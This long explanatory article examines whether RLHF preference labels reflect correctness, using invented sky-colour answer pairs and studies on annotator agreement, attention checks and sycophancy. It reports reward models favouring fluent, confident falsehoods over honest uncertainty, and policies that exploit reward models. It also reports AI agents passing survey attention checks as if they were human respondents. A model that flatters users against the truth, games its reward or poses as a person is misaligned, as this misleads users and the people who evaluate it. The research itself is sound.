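# When Annotator Preferences Fail to Show Which Answer Is Correct

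## What does an annotator's preference record, and how is it used in training?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage they call post-training. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer.

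An annotator is a person who compares or rates a model's outputs, either for pay or as a user of a product. A completion is one answer that a language model gives to a prompt, and a preference label is the record that an annotator chose one completion over another. An answer is correct if it is true or does what the task requires, regardless of who likes it. RLHF does not directly measure correctness, so correctness affects training only to the extent that annotators notice it and base their choices on it.

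### From a prompt to a trained policy

Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summaries of text. The standard version for chatbots comes from InstructGPT, a family of models built at the AI company OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
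2. For another 33,000 or so prompts, contractors ranked several completions from best to worst. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a completion and returns a single number, the score.
3. The language model, which at this point goes by the name of policy, wrote fresh completions to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that high-scoring completions became more likely.

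Nobody reads the completions in the third step. The annotators' judgement reaches the policy only through the scores, and so do any mistaken labels. There is one brake. The developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of the model it started as:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.02. The penalty is used because a policy trained heavily to raise its score can learn to produce completions that score well but that people would not like.

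Suppose an annotator sees the prompt "What colour is the sky on a clear day at noon?" with two completions, "The sky is blue" and "The sky is green", and picks blue. The reward model's training data gains one entry with three parts: the prompt, the chosen completion and the rejected one. The entry doesn't record why the annotator chose blue or whether they checked the answer.

### What the annotator sees

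InstructGPT's annotators recorded much more than the training used. They first rated each completion's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered a set of yes-or-no questions, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained invented facts or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the prompt's four to nine completions, and the interface encouraged ties between those that seemed about equally good. A ranking of four completions yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The developers dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the remaining pairs. That training had no separate term for whether an annotator had marked a completion as containing invented facts.

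In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected preferences through a chat window. The annotator wrote a message, saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. For a separate dataset, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

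Anthropic's annotators also marked how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the scale as having eight points, which leaves no middle position for a tie. Other interfaces use five points with a tie in the centre, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Most of this detail is dropped before training. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference strength and used the rest as equally weighted binary labels. An annotator who found "green" absurd and one who found "blue" moderately better would therefore have contributed the same label with the same weight.

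Some choices come from ordinary users. Lambert shows two completions that ChatGPT offered during normal use. Their content is so similar that it is hard to see what choosing one over the other would mean. Depending on the product, the developer may train on such choices or only use them to compare models.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two completions, then

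P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives "The sky is blue" a score of 1 and "The sky is green" a score of −1. The gap is 2, and 1 / (1 + e^−2) is about 0.88, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose blue 88% of the time. A gap of zero would mean an even split. Scores of 101 and 99 would also give 88%, because only the difference matters. This let Ouyang and colleagues shift all their scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero, which means that zero on this scale doesn't mark a boundary between true and false.

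The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the gap from the annotators' choices. If 90 of 100 annotators choose blue, the odds are 9 to 1, and the gap that gives those odds is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training finds this gap by reducing a number called the loss. For each label, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. At a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 for a blue label and 2.13 for a green one. Averaged over 90 blue labels and 10 green ones, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of blue is 0.9. If all 100 labels were blue, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so something outside the formula would have to stop the gap from growing. Ouyang and colleagues made only one pass through their data, because further passes soon made predictions on new comparisons worse.

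Real datasets rarely contain a hundred votes on the same pair of answers. The reward model is a neural network trained on comparisons from thousands of prompts, so its score for "The sky is blue" also depends on how annotators judged other short answers and answers to other questions about nature.

### Correctness, approval and prediction

The sky example involves correctness, approval and the reward model's prediction, which are easy to confuse. Whether "The sky is blue" is correct depends on the light that reaches the ground at noon, so an instrument could check it. Approval depends on people, and 90% of them chose this answer in the example. The reward model's prediction is computed from scores, and was 88% in one version above and 90% in the other.

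Training moves a reward model's predictions towards the choices annotators make. Bai and colleagues found that predictions closely matched actual choices when they trained a reward model on helpfulness data alone, and that the model was slightly underconfident when they added harmlessness data. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other annotators. Neither test measured whether the chosen answers were correct. If 90% of annotators preferred a false answer to a true one, a perfectly calibrated reward model would score the false answer 2.2 points higher.

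Bai and colleagues give an example of a reward model preferring a wrong answer. The prompt asks how a US presidential election works. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other response is fluent but wrong. It gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the correct figures are 538 and 270. The reward model strongly favoured the fluent response. The researchers had written that response, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data. On the test set it came from, the model picked the better response 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. But in all three of its confident errors on that set, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest "I don't know."

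A label is also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes all the answers are wrong. Given "The sky is green" and "The sky is a painted ceiling", a sensible annotator will choose green, and the dataset will record it as a chosen completion in the same format as any true answer. The "chosen" column is therefore not a list of right answers, but its labels can still help a reward model rank answers correctly. If the model scores "The sky is blue" 2.2 above green and green 1 above the ceiling, then blue is 3.2 above the ceiling, and the model will predict that blue is preferred to the ceiling 96% of the time, even though no one has compared them.

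### Why developers turned to preferences

Most requests to chatbots have no reference answer. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were classification and question answering, the tasks that automatic scoring suits best. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. This question has no reference answer, but a reader can give an opinion in half a minute.

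Judging a result also tends to be easier than producing one. According to RLHF Book's 2026 talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, people can often recognise a good result even when they can't write down the exact formula a computer needs. For example, a viewer can pick the better of two backflips without being able to specify the movement of every joint. Lambert calls the same intuition one of the main reasons that preference data work so well. It may not hold for long factual answers, because annotators can't always check quickly whether an answer is true, whereas a viewer sees the whole backflip.

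The method spread because its early results were good. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Truthfulness also improved. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented material was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. Part of that gain may come from the written demonstrations. InstructGPT was trained with both demonstrations and preference labels, and GPT-3 with neither, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

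### Instructions and agreement in 2022

The meaning of a label depends on what the annotator was trying to do. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators labelling the InstructGPT training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that "this is what we really care about". Even then, annotators could prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one if the stakes were low. A training label could therefore favour the less truthful of two answers and still be correct under the instructions the annotator was given.

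Anthropic told its annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only helpful and honest responses. However, Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and report that the annotators often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking.

The two projects also differed in how often people agreed. The InstructGPT annotators who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a group who had produced none agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had screened the training group partly on agreement with the researchers' own rankings. Bai and colleagues selected annotators by spot-checking the quality of their writing, without screening for agreement, and found afterwards that researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The 73%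 figure compares annotators with each other and the 63% figure compares annotators with researchers, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to quality.

Ignoring ties, if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair of completions, the higher figure of 72.6% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16, or a score gap of 1.6. This doesn't show which side was right, because annotators who share a misconception can agree on a wrong answer.

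### Preference data in 2026

Developers publish much less about current practice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text, which leaves open whether people or models made the choices. Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5.5's training mix may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

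Preference training is now one part of a longer process. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the single three-step sequence of 2022 to recipes in which developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. Developers now also routinely train on rewards from automatic checks or scoring rubrics, as well as on preferences (*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, 2026).

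For the largest model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained several specialist "teachers" and then trained the final model to match each teacher's word-by-word probabilities on prompts suited to that teacher. The alignment teacher, which was trained with RLHF, handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, which aimed partly at chat quality. Other teachers covered reasoning, software tools and images.

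NVIDIA has also changed its reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. Its training still depends on human choices, which come from NVIDIA's public HelpSteer3 dataset and from Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of different models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same two sources. NVIDIA says it switched because generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and are harder for a policy to exploit, though *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that substantial failures remain.

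Other models use human annotators less directly or not at all. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses "RLHF" to mean training against a ready-made open reward model, with no new human labels. It takes its prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, but does not train on that dataset's preference labels. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a language model rated more than six million completions from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality, and the developers built preference pairs from those ratings. "Preference data" in a 2026 model may therefore mean a person's choice, a prediction of such a choice, or another model's rating. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and he knows of no open model whose developers have released both all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

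## What can a choice between two answers about the colour of the sky tell us?

Almost everyone knows what colour the sky is, so readers can easily see how much a preference label about it adds. The five pairs below are invented examples.

| Pair | Prompt | Completion A | Completion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | What colour is the sky on a clear day at noon? | The sky is blue. | The sky is green. |
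| Short or long | What colour is the sky on a clear day at noon? | Blue. | On a clear day at noon, the sky is a bright blue. |
| Sea or scattering | Why is the sky blue? | The sky is blue because it reflects the colour of the sea. | Air scatters the short waves more than the long ones so the blue, it comes at you from all over, and red mostly goes straight. |
| Brief or full | What colour is the sky? | Blue. | Blue by day, red at sunset and black at night. |
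| Violet or green | What colour is the sky on a clear day at noon? | The sky is violet. | The sky is green. |

### Blue or green

These two completions differ by one word. Nearly every annotator knows which is true and has no other reason to prefer either, so the preferred answer is also the correct one. The developer learns nothing about the sky when an annotator picks blue, because the developer already knew the answer. The choice is better evidence about the annotator, since someone who picks green has probably misclicked, misread the instructions or stopped reading.

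In real preference collection, the developer wants to infer the quality of an unchecked answer from an annotator's choice. This only works if the annotator knows the correct answer or can work it out. Almost any annotator knows that the sky is blue rather than green, so a correct choice here is weak evidence that annotators will choose correctly on harder questions.

### Two correct answers

The answers "Blue." and "On a clear day at noon, the sky is a bright blue." are both correct, so an annotator's choice between them cannot be evidence of correctness. The annotator may prefer short answers or full sentences, or may have no preference and choose one only because the interface requires it.

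In survey research, a non-attitude is an answer that someone gives because a question demands one, without having an opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, often correlated only weakly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to preference data. They argue that annotators have no meaningful preferences about generic greetings and "routine factual responses", so their ratings of these carry no information about values.

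Ghafouri and colleagues took their evidence from two public datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, both on scales that run up to 100. The researchers used sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%).

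In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator rated the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, on different occasions. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which are opinions people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of the remaining five cases, four looked like confusion about the task and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

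In all 44 cases, the ratings had already diverged by 15 points, so the share of non-attitudes among them (57%) is not the share in PRISM as a whole. The researchers also used the content to classify the cases, counting a large swing as a non-attitude if the content offered no plausible basis for an opinion. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows partly from the definition.

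The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Because the 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, although the paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the shift that filtering produces. Annotators who put most items near 100 also have less room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Both figures concern harm ratings rather than factual questions, and harm ratings have no answer key, so neither figure shows which annotators judged better.

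For the short-or-long pair, the claim about routine factual responses seems right. Many annotators will have no real preference between the two answers, so their labels will be close to random.

If the claim means that the label carries no useful signal, it is wrong for a choice between blue and green. The fact is just as routine, yet an attentive annotator who saw the pair ten times should choose blue every time. Ghafouri and colleagues limit their "no signal" claim to values, and they accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The format also matters, because the annotator who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 might still have preferred it to an insult in every comparison.

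A small retest gives some idea of how stable choices are when both answers are acceptable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (74%) where they had first called an answer "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

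Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time. Ignoring ties, they will make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so the retest result is consistent with people picking the answer they usually favour four times out of five. Guessing would give 50%. The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones. Because the pairs were mostly a matter of taste, the result applies better to the choice between a short and a long answer than to the choice between blue and green.

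### Sea or scattering

The third pair requires an explanation, and the wrong answer is better written. The idea behind it does circulate. In the Physics Forums thread *Why is there a lack of consistency in portrayals of the visible light spectrum?*, one user asks whether the sky's colour is "just the reflection of sea water". It can't be, since the sky is just as blue over a desert a thousand kilometres from the coast.

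The clumsy answer is right. Sunlight contains all the visible colours. The oxygen and nitrogen molecules in air are much smaller than a wavelength of light, and they deflect some of the sunlight in all directions. Physicists call this Rayleigh scattering. The amount of light scattered is proportional to 1/λ⁴, where λ is the wavelength. Blue light at 450 nanometres (billionths of a metre) therefore scatters more than red light at 650 nanometres by a factor of

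(650 / 450)⁴ ≈ 4.4

Someone looking at the sky away from the sun sees light that the air has scattered, and that light has more blue relative to red than direct sunlight.

But violet light has an even shorter wavelength than blue, and by the formula it scatters about 1.6 times as much at 400 nanometres as blue light does at 450. Smith points out in *Human color vision and the unsaturated blue color of the daytime sky* (2005) that scattering alone would justify calling the sky violet just as well as blue. Measured skylight is weaker at the shortest wavelengths than the formula predicts, but according to Weiss in *Science News*, it is still roughly as intense at violet wavelengths as at blue ones.

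The rest of the explanation lies in the eye, which detects colour with three types of cone cell, whose sensitivities peak at 570, 543 and 442 nanometres. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look the same if they produce the same three cone responses. For instance, a suitable mixture of red and green light matches a pure yellow. Smith calculated that skylight produces the same cone responses as a mixture of pure blue light and white light, so people see a pale blue.

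An annotator needs to know only a little of this physics to reject the answer about the sea. Suppose that 30 of 100 annotators know about scattering, and that 27 of them choose the correct but clumsy answer. Suppose that 21 of the other 70 also choose it, perhaps because it sounds technical. The correct answer then gets 48 votes and the wrong one gets 52. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer would score 0.08 higher, which is close to a tie.

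In this example, 21 of the 48 correct labels come from people who don't know the physics. A label for scattering raises the probability that the annotator knows the physics from 30% to 56%, and a label for the sea lowers it to about 6%. Three annotators knew the right explanation and still chose the wrong one, so the probability doesn't fall to zero. They might have been judging which answer was easier to read.

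### Brief or full

The question "What colour is the sky?" doesn't specify a time of day. "Blue" is the conventional answer, while "Blue by day, red at sunset and black at night" covers more cases but is slightly inaccurate. According to a physics FAQ hosted by the German research centre DESY, people see red and orange when they look towards the setting sun because the air has scattered the blue light out of their line of sight. The sky overhead is still blue at sunset, and Smith notes that absorption by ozone is a major cause of that blue. An annotator who prefers the longer answer gets two extra claims, but the one about sunset is overstated.

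The choice depends mostly on what the annotator thinks the user wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean actionable. Each can apply their own reading with perfect consistency, so retesting them would not reveal the difference. If 60 of 100 annotators want completeness and 40 want brevity, the best-fitting score gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.4, in favour of the longer answer. The labels would not show that all 100 agreed on the facts about the sky.

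### Violet or green

Both of these answers are wrong, like the green sky and the painted ceiling, but violet is arguably less wrong. Skylight contains plenty of violet light, and an annotator who knows this may choose violet for that reason. Others may choose it because violet looks closer to blue, or may simply guess. All of them would produce the same label as someone who believes that the sky is violet.

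Unlike a label that records only which answer the annotator preferred, the 1-to-7 quality ratings that InstructGPT's annotators gave would show the problem, since a sensible annotator would give both answers a low score.

### How often do models still get easy questions wrong?

A pair of answers like "blue" and "green" can only arise if a model gets an easy question wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often that still happens. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four close variants.

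The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure required a model to answer all four variants in a set correctly four times each, and these models did so for 86% of the sets on average.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it, so models should make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions than on these. Human raters working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions in the final sets right even after the researchers had removed any that more than one of four raters missed.

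Mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure on text-only sets, compared with 64% to 89% on sets with images. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, two of the models' weakest areas.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had either solved the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail or accepted a false premise. A model would make a comparable mistake if it answered "blue" when asked the colour of the sky at noon on the Moon, where the sky is black.

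The scores also show how rarely an annotator would see a right answer next to a wrong one. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model and the best performer on the test, got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%. Its four answers therefore included both right and wrong ones on only 0.4% of questions. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figure was 31%.

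If a developer samples two answers to an easy question from one of the best models, both will almost always be right or, occasionally, both wrong. The annotator must then choose mostly on style, as in the short-or-long pair. Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's would produce more pairs in which only one answer is right.

### What does a check question prove?

A choice between blue and green is still useful as a check question, an item with a known answer that a developer includes to test whether an annotator is paying attention. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes such checks in the collection of Community Alignment, a preference dataset with annotators from several countries. During the training phase, 9.4% of the annotators' tasks were attention tests in which only one response addressed the prompt. For example, a request for a school science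 essay might come with an essay, a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. The organisers removed more than 350 annotators who failed multiple quality or performance checks. They also asked annotators to explain some of their choices in writing, although people sometimes defend a choice they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

Suppose a developer uses 20 check questions as easy as blue against green and requires a perfect score.

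| Annotator | Chance of getting one item right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, knows about scattering | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Careful, believes the sky reflects the sea | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Careful on half the items, guesses on the rest | 0.745 | 0.003 |
| Guesses every time | 0.5 | 0.000001 |

A careful annotator is about 860,000 times as likely to get a perfect score as someone who guesses. But an annotator who thinks the sky is blue because it reflects the sea is exactly as likely to pass as one who knows the physics, so the developer can't use a pass to tell which of them it has hired. Requiring a perfect score also rejects 18% of careful annotators. Allowing one mistake would pass 98% of them and about one guesser in 50,000.

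Real attention checks are less clear-cut. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) examines an earlier survey experiment with four of them. One asked for the respondent's favourite colour but included an instruction to select red and green regardless. Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each check, but the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, so many respondents passed one check and failed another. Inattentive people can pass by chance, and misreading an instruction can cause an attentive person to fail.

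Passing is also weak evidence of good judgement on the real task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, describes an annotator who passed the attention checks but barely agreed with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The average agreement was 0.13, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, annotators passed the attention check more than 97% of the time but still made systematic errors.

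Checks work better when they look like ordinary tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Some checks told the annotator to select the first option. Others looked like normal comparisons, but were ones where a reward model predicted the preferred answer with high confidence. Both types separated better annotators from worse ones, but the realistic checks produced a larger gap between the two groups in accuracy on the remaining questions.

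Choosing check questions this way risks putting wrong answers in the key, because a reward model's confidence reflects which answer people are likely to choose. If annotators strongly preferred the answer about the sea to the one about scattering, that pair could become a check question, and the annotators who knew the physics would fail it. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the reward model's selection, which would prevent this if the experts checked the facts.

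Annotators may also adjust their effort to the test. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, an annotator earns a bonus for doing well enough on n check questions. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who earns the bonus would shrink exponentially as n grew. But a more reliable test lets annotators expect to pass with less effort, so their expected scores move closer to the pass mark. The uncertainty then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). At that rate, increasing the number of checks from 20 to 80 would reduce the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.4.

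A developer who wants to know whether annotators believe the sea explanation has to ask them about it, because more questions about the colour of the sky won't help.

### AI tools can pass the checks too

Check questions also rest on the assumption that a person is answering them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials.

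Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five of the tests separated the two groups well, but the ordinary attention check did not. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of those five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

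A study that Prolific funded found much less. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that probably wasn't written by a person, compared with around 16% of 400 responses on Mechanical Turk. The participants had high approval ratings, which may have lowered these numbers. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outside researchers can't verify it because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection tool.

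Partial use of AI is probably more common than full automation. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one to answer open-ended questions.

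These figures come from online studies and crowdwork, mostly on writing tasks, and may not apply to contractors whom an AI developer screens and supervises. Choosing between two one-line answers about the sky takes a single click, so a chatbot would save the annotator almost no effort, though it would save much more when comparing two long technical answers.

AI help could make some labels more accurate. An annotator who pasted "Why is the sky blue?" into a current chatbot would probably learn that the cause is scattering and reject the answer about the sea. The label would then be correct, but the dataset would record a language model's judgement as a human preference.

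## Why would an attentive person prefer a wrong or badly reasoned answer?

Attention checks can catch annotators who aren't reading, but an annotator can read both completions carefully and still choose the wrong one. Careless clicking mostly produces random error, which favours each completion about equally often and averages out over many labels. Careful people who choose wrongly often do so for the same reasons and in the same direction, and collecting more labels from similar people doesn't remove this systematic error.

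### The annotator believes the wrong answer

An annotator who thinks the sky is blue because it reflects the sea will judge the correct explanation to be wrong. Attention makes this person's labels worse, because a careful reader with the false belief would reject the correct explanation almost every time, while someone clicking at random would reject it half the time.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how people judge well-argued falsehoods. They gathered 266 misconceptions, including that Georgia produces the most peaches in the US (California does) and that the sun looks yellow from space (it looks white). For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph arguing for the misconception and another refuting it. Crowdworkers saw a message from a user who held the misconception, read both paragraphs and chose the better reply.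 The researchers collected five choices per misconception, 1,330 in all, and asked the crowdworkers not to look anything up.

People usually chose the true paragraph, but less reliably when the misconception was harder, meaning that Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave it a higher probability of being true. That probability is only a rough guide to how many people believe the misconception.

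The researchers call the false paragraphs sycophantic because they agree with the user at the expense of the truth. But the crowdworkers weren't the user, so a wish to hear agreement probably doesn't explain their mistakes. Either they already believed the misconception or the argument persuaded them. The experiment can't show which, because the crowdworkers chose a reply without saying what they had believed beforehand.

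The researchers also scored the paragraphs with the reward model behind Claude 2, whose training data included human preference labels for helpfulness. It scored the false paragraph above a short denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This may be partly because only the false paragraph gave reasons. When the true reply also explained the error, it usually scored higher than the false paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions the false paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

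These results probably overstate how often people would prefer an ordinary wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model's scores to pick each false paragraph from 4,096 attempts, and they describe no such selection for the true ones. Some of the hardest misconceptions are also partly matters of judgement, such as the claim that processed food has made human diets worse. They warn that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true, in which case a crowdworker who preferred the supposedly false paragraph was right.

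### Checking facts takes longer than judging style

An annotator who has no view on the question has to work to find out which answer is true, but can see tone, fluency and layout at a glance.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much different kinds of error affect people's overall ratings. Their 900 outputs came from four language models and from human writers, and covered three tasks: summarising news articles, describing products and giving how-to instructions. One group of annotators marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error:

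- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims beyond a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality rating. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less. Four of the ten types made no difference, perhaps because each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs.

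The low weight on factual errors could mean that the people rating quality noticed the errors and didn't mind much, or that they never noticed them. Refusals are obvious to anyone who reads the output, and the annotators looking for errors had an agreement score of 0.94 on them, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their score on factual errors was 0.64, the lowest for any error type.

The pay suggests how much checking was practical. Annotators earned £0.30 for rating the quality of a pair of outputs, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than about 83 seconds on a pair, including the time to read a prompt that might contain a whole news article. Someone who spent five minutes checking the facts in each pair would have earned £3.60 an hour. The annotators looking for errors earned £0.60 a pair, which at the same hourly rate allowed less than three minutes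 to check two outputs for every type of error. Their instructions asked them to use Wikipedia or Google to check the facts.

An annotator who can't check everything may fall back on a general impression. Hosking and colleagues found evidence of this in their attention check, which paired an ordinary output with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators gave the mismatched output a lower rating more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the mismatched outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. "The sky is blue" is true even as an answer to a question about making gin. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which annotators first decided that a response was bad and then became more likely to see specific errors in it.

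Checking also finds fewer errors as models improve. If 97% of a model's answers to easy questions are right, an annotator has to check about 33 of them to find one error. People may respond by trusting the model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in an experiment that a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. Arguing for the truth gave human advisers a clearer advantage than AI advisers. The AI advisers' messages were about four times as long as the humans', so trust may not be the only reason they were persuasive.

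### Confident wording reads as knowledge

In conversation, people tend to hedge more when they are guessing than when they know the answer. A language model can sound cautious or confident on request. In a second experiment, with 1,500 outputs, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or authoritative tone, or in simple or complex language. As before, one group of annotators marked errors and another rated quality. A third group rated how assertive and complex each output was.

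The instructions might have changed how many errors the models really made. To estimate the true rate, the researchers examined 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The figures for factual errors leave out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Annotators found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of outputs | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
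| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Annotators marked errors in the cautious outputs more than half as often as the researchers did, but in the authoritative outputs only about one-eleventh as often. The researchers found more errors in the authoritative outputs than in those of either other tone, yet annotators marked the fewest errors there.

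Overall quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The direction of cause isn't clear, because a good answer may strike people as assertive. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would have lowered the cautious outputs' ratings whatever their tone.

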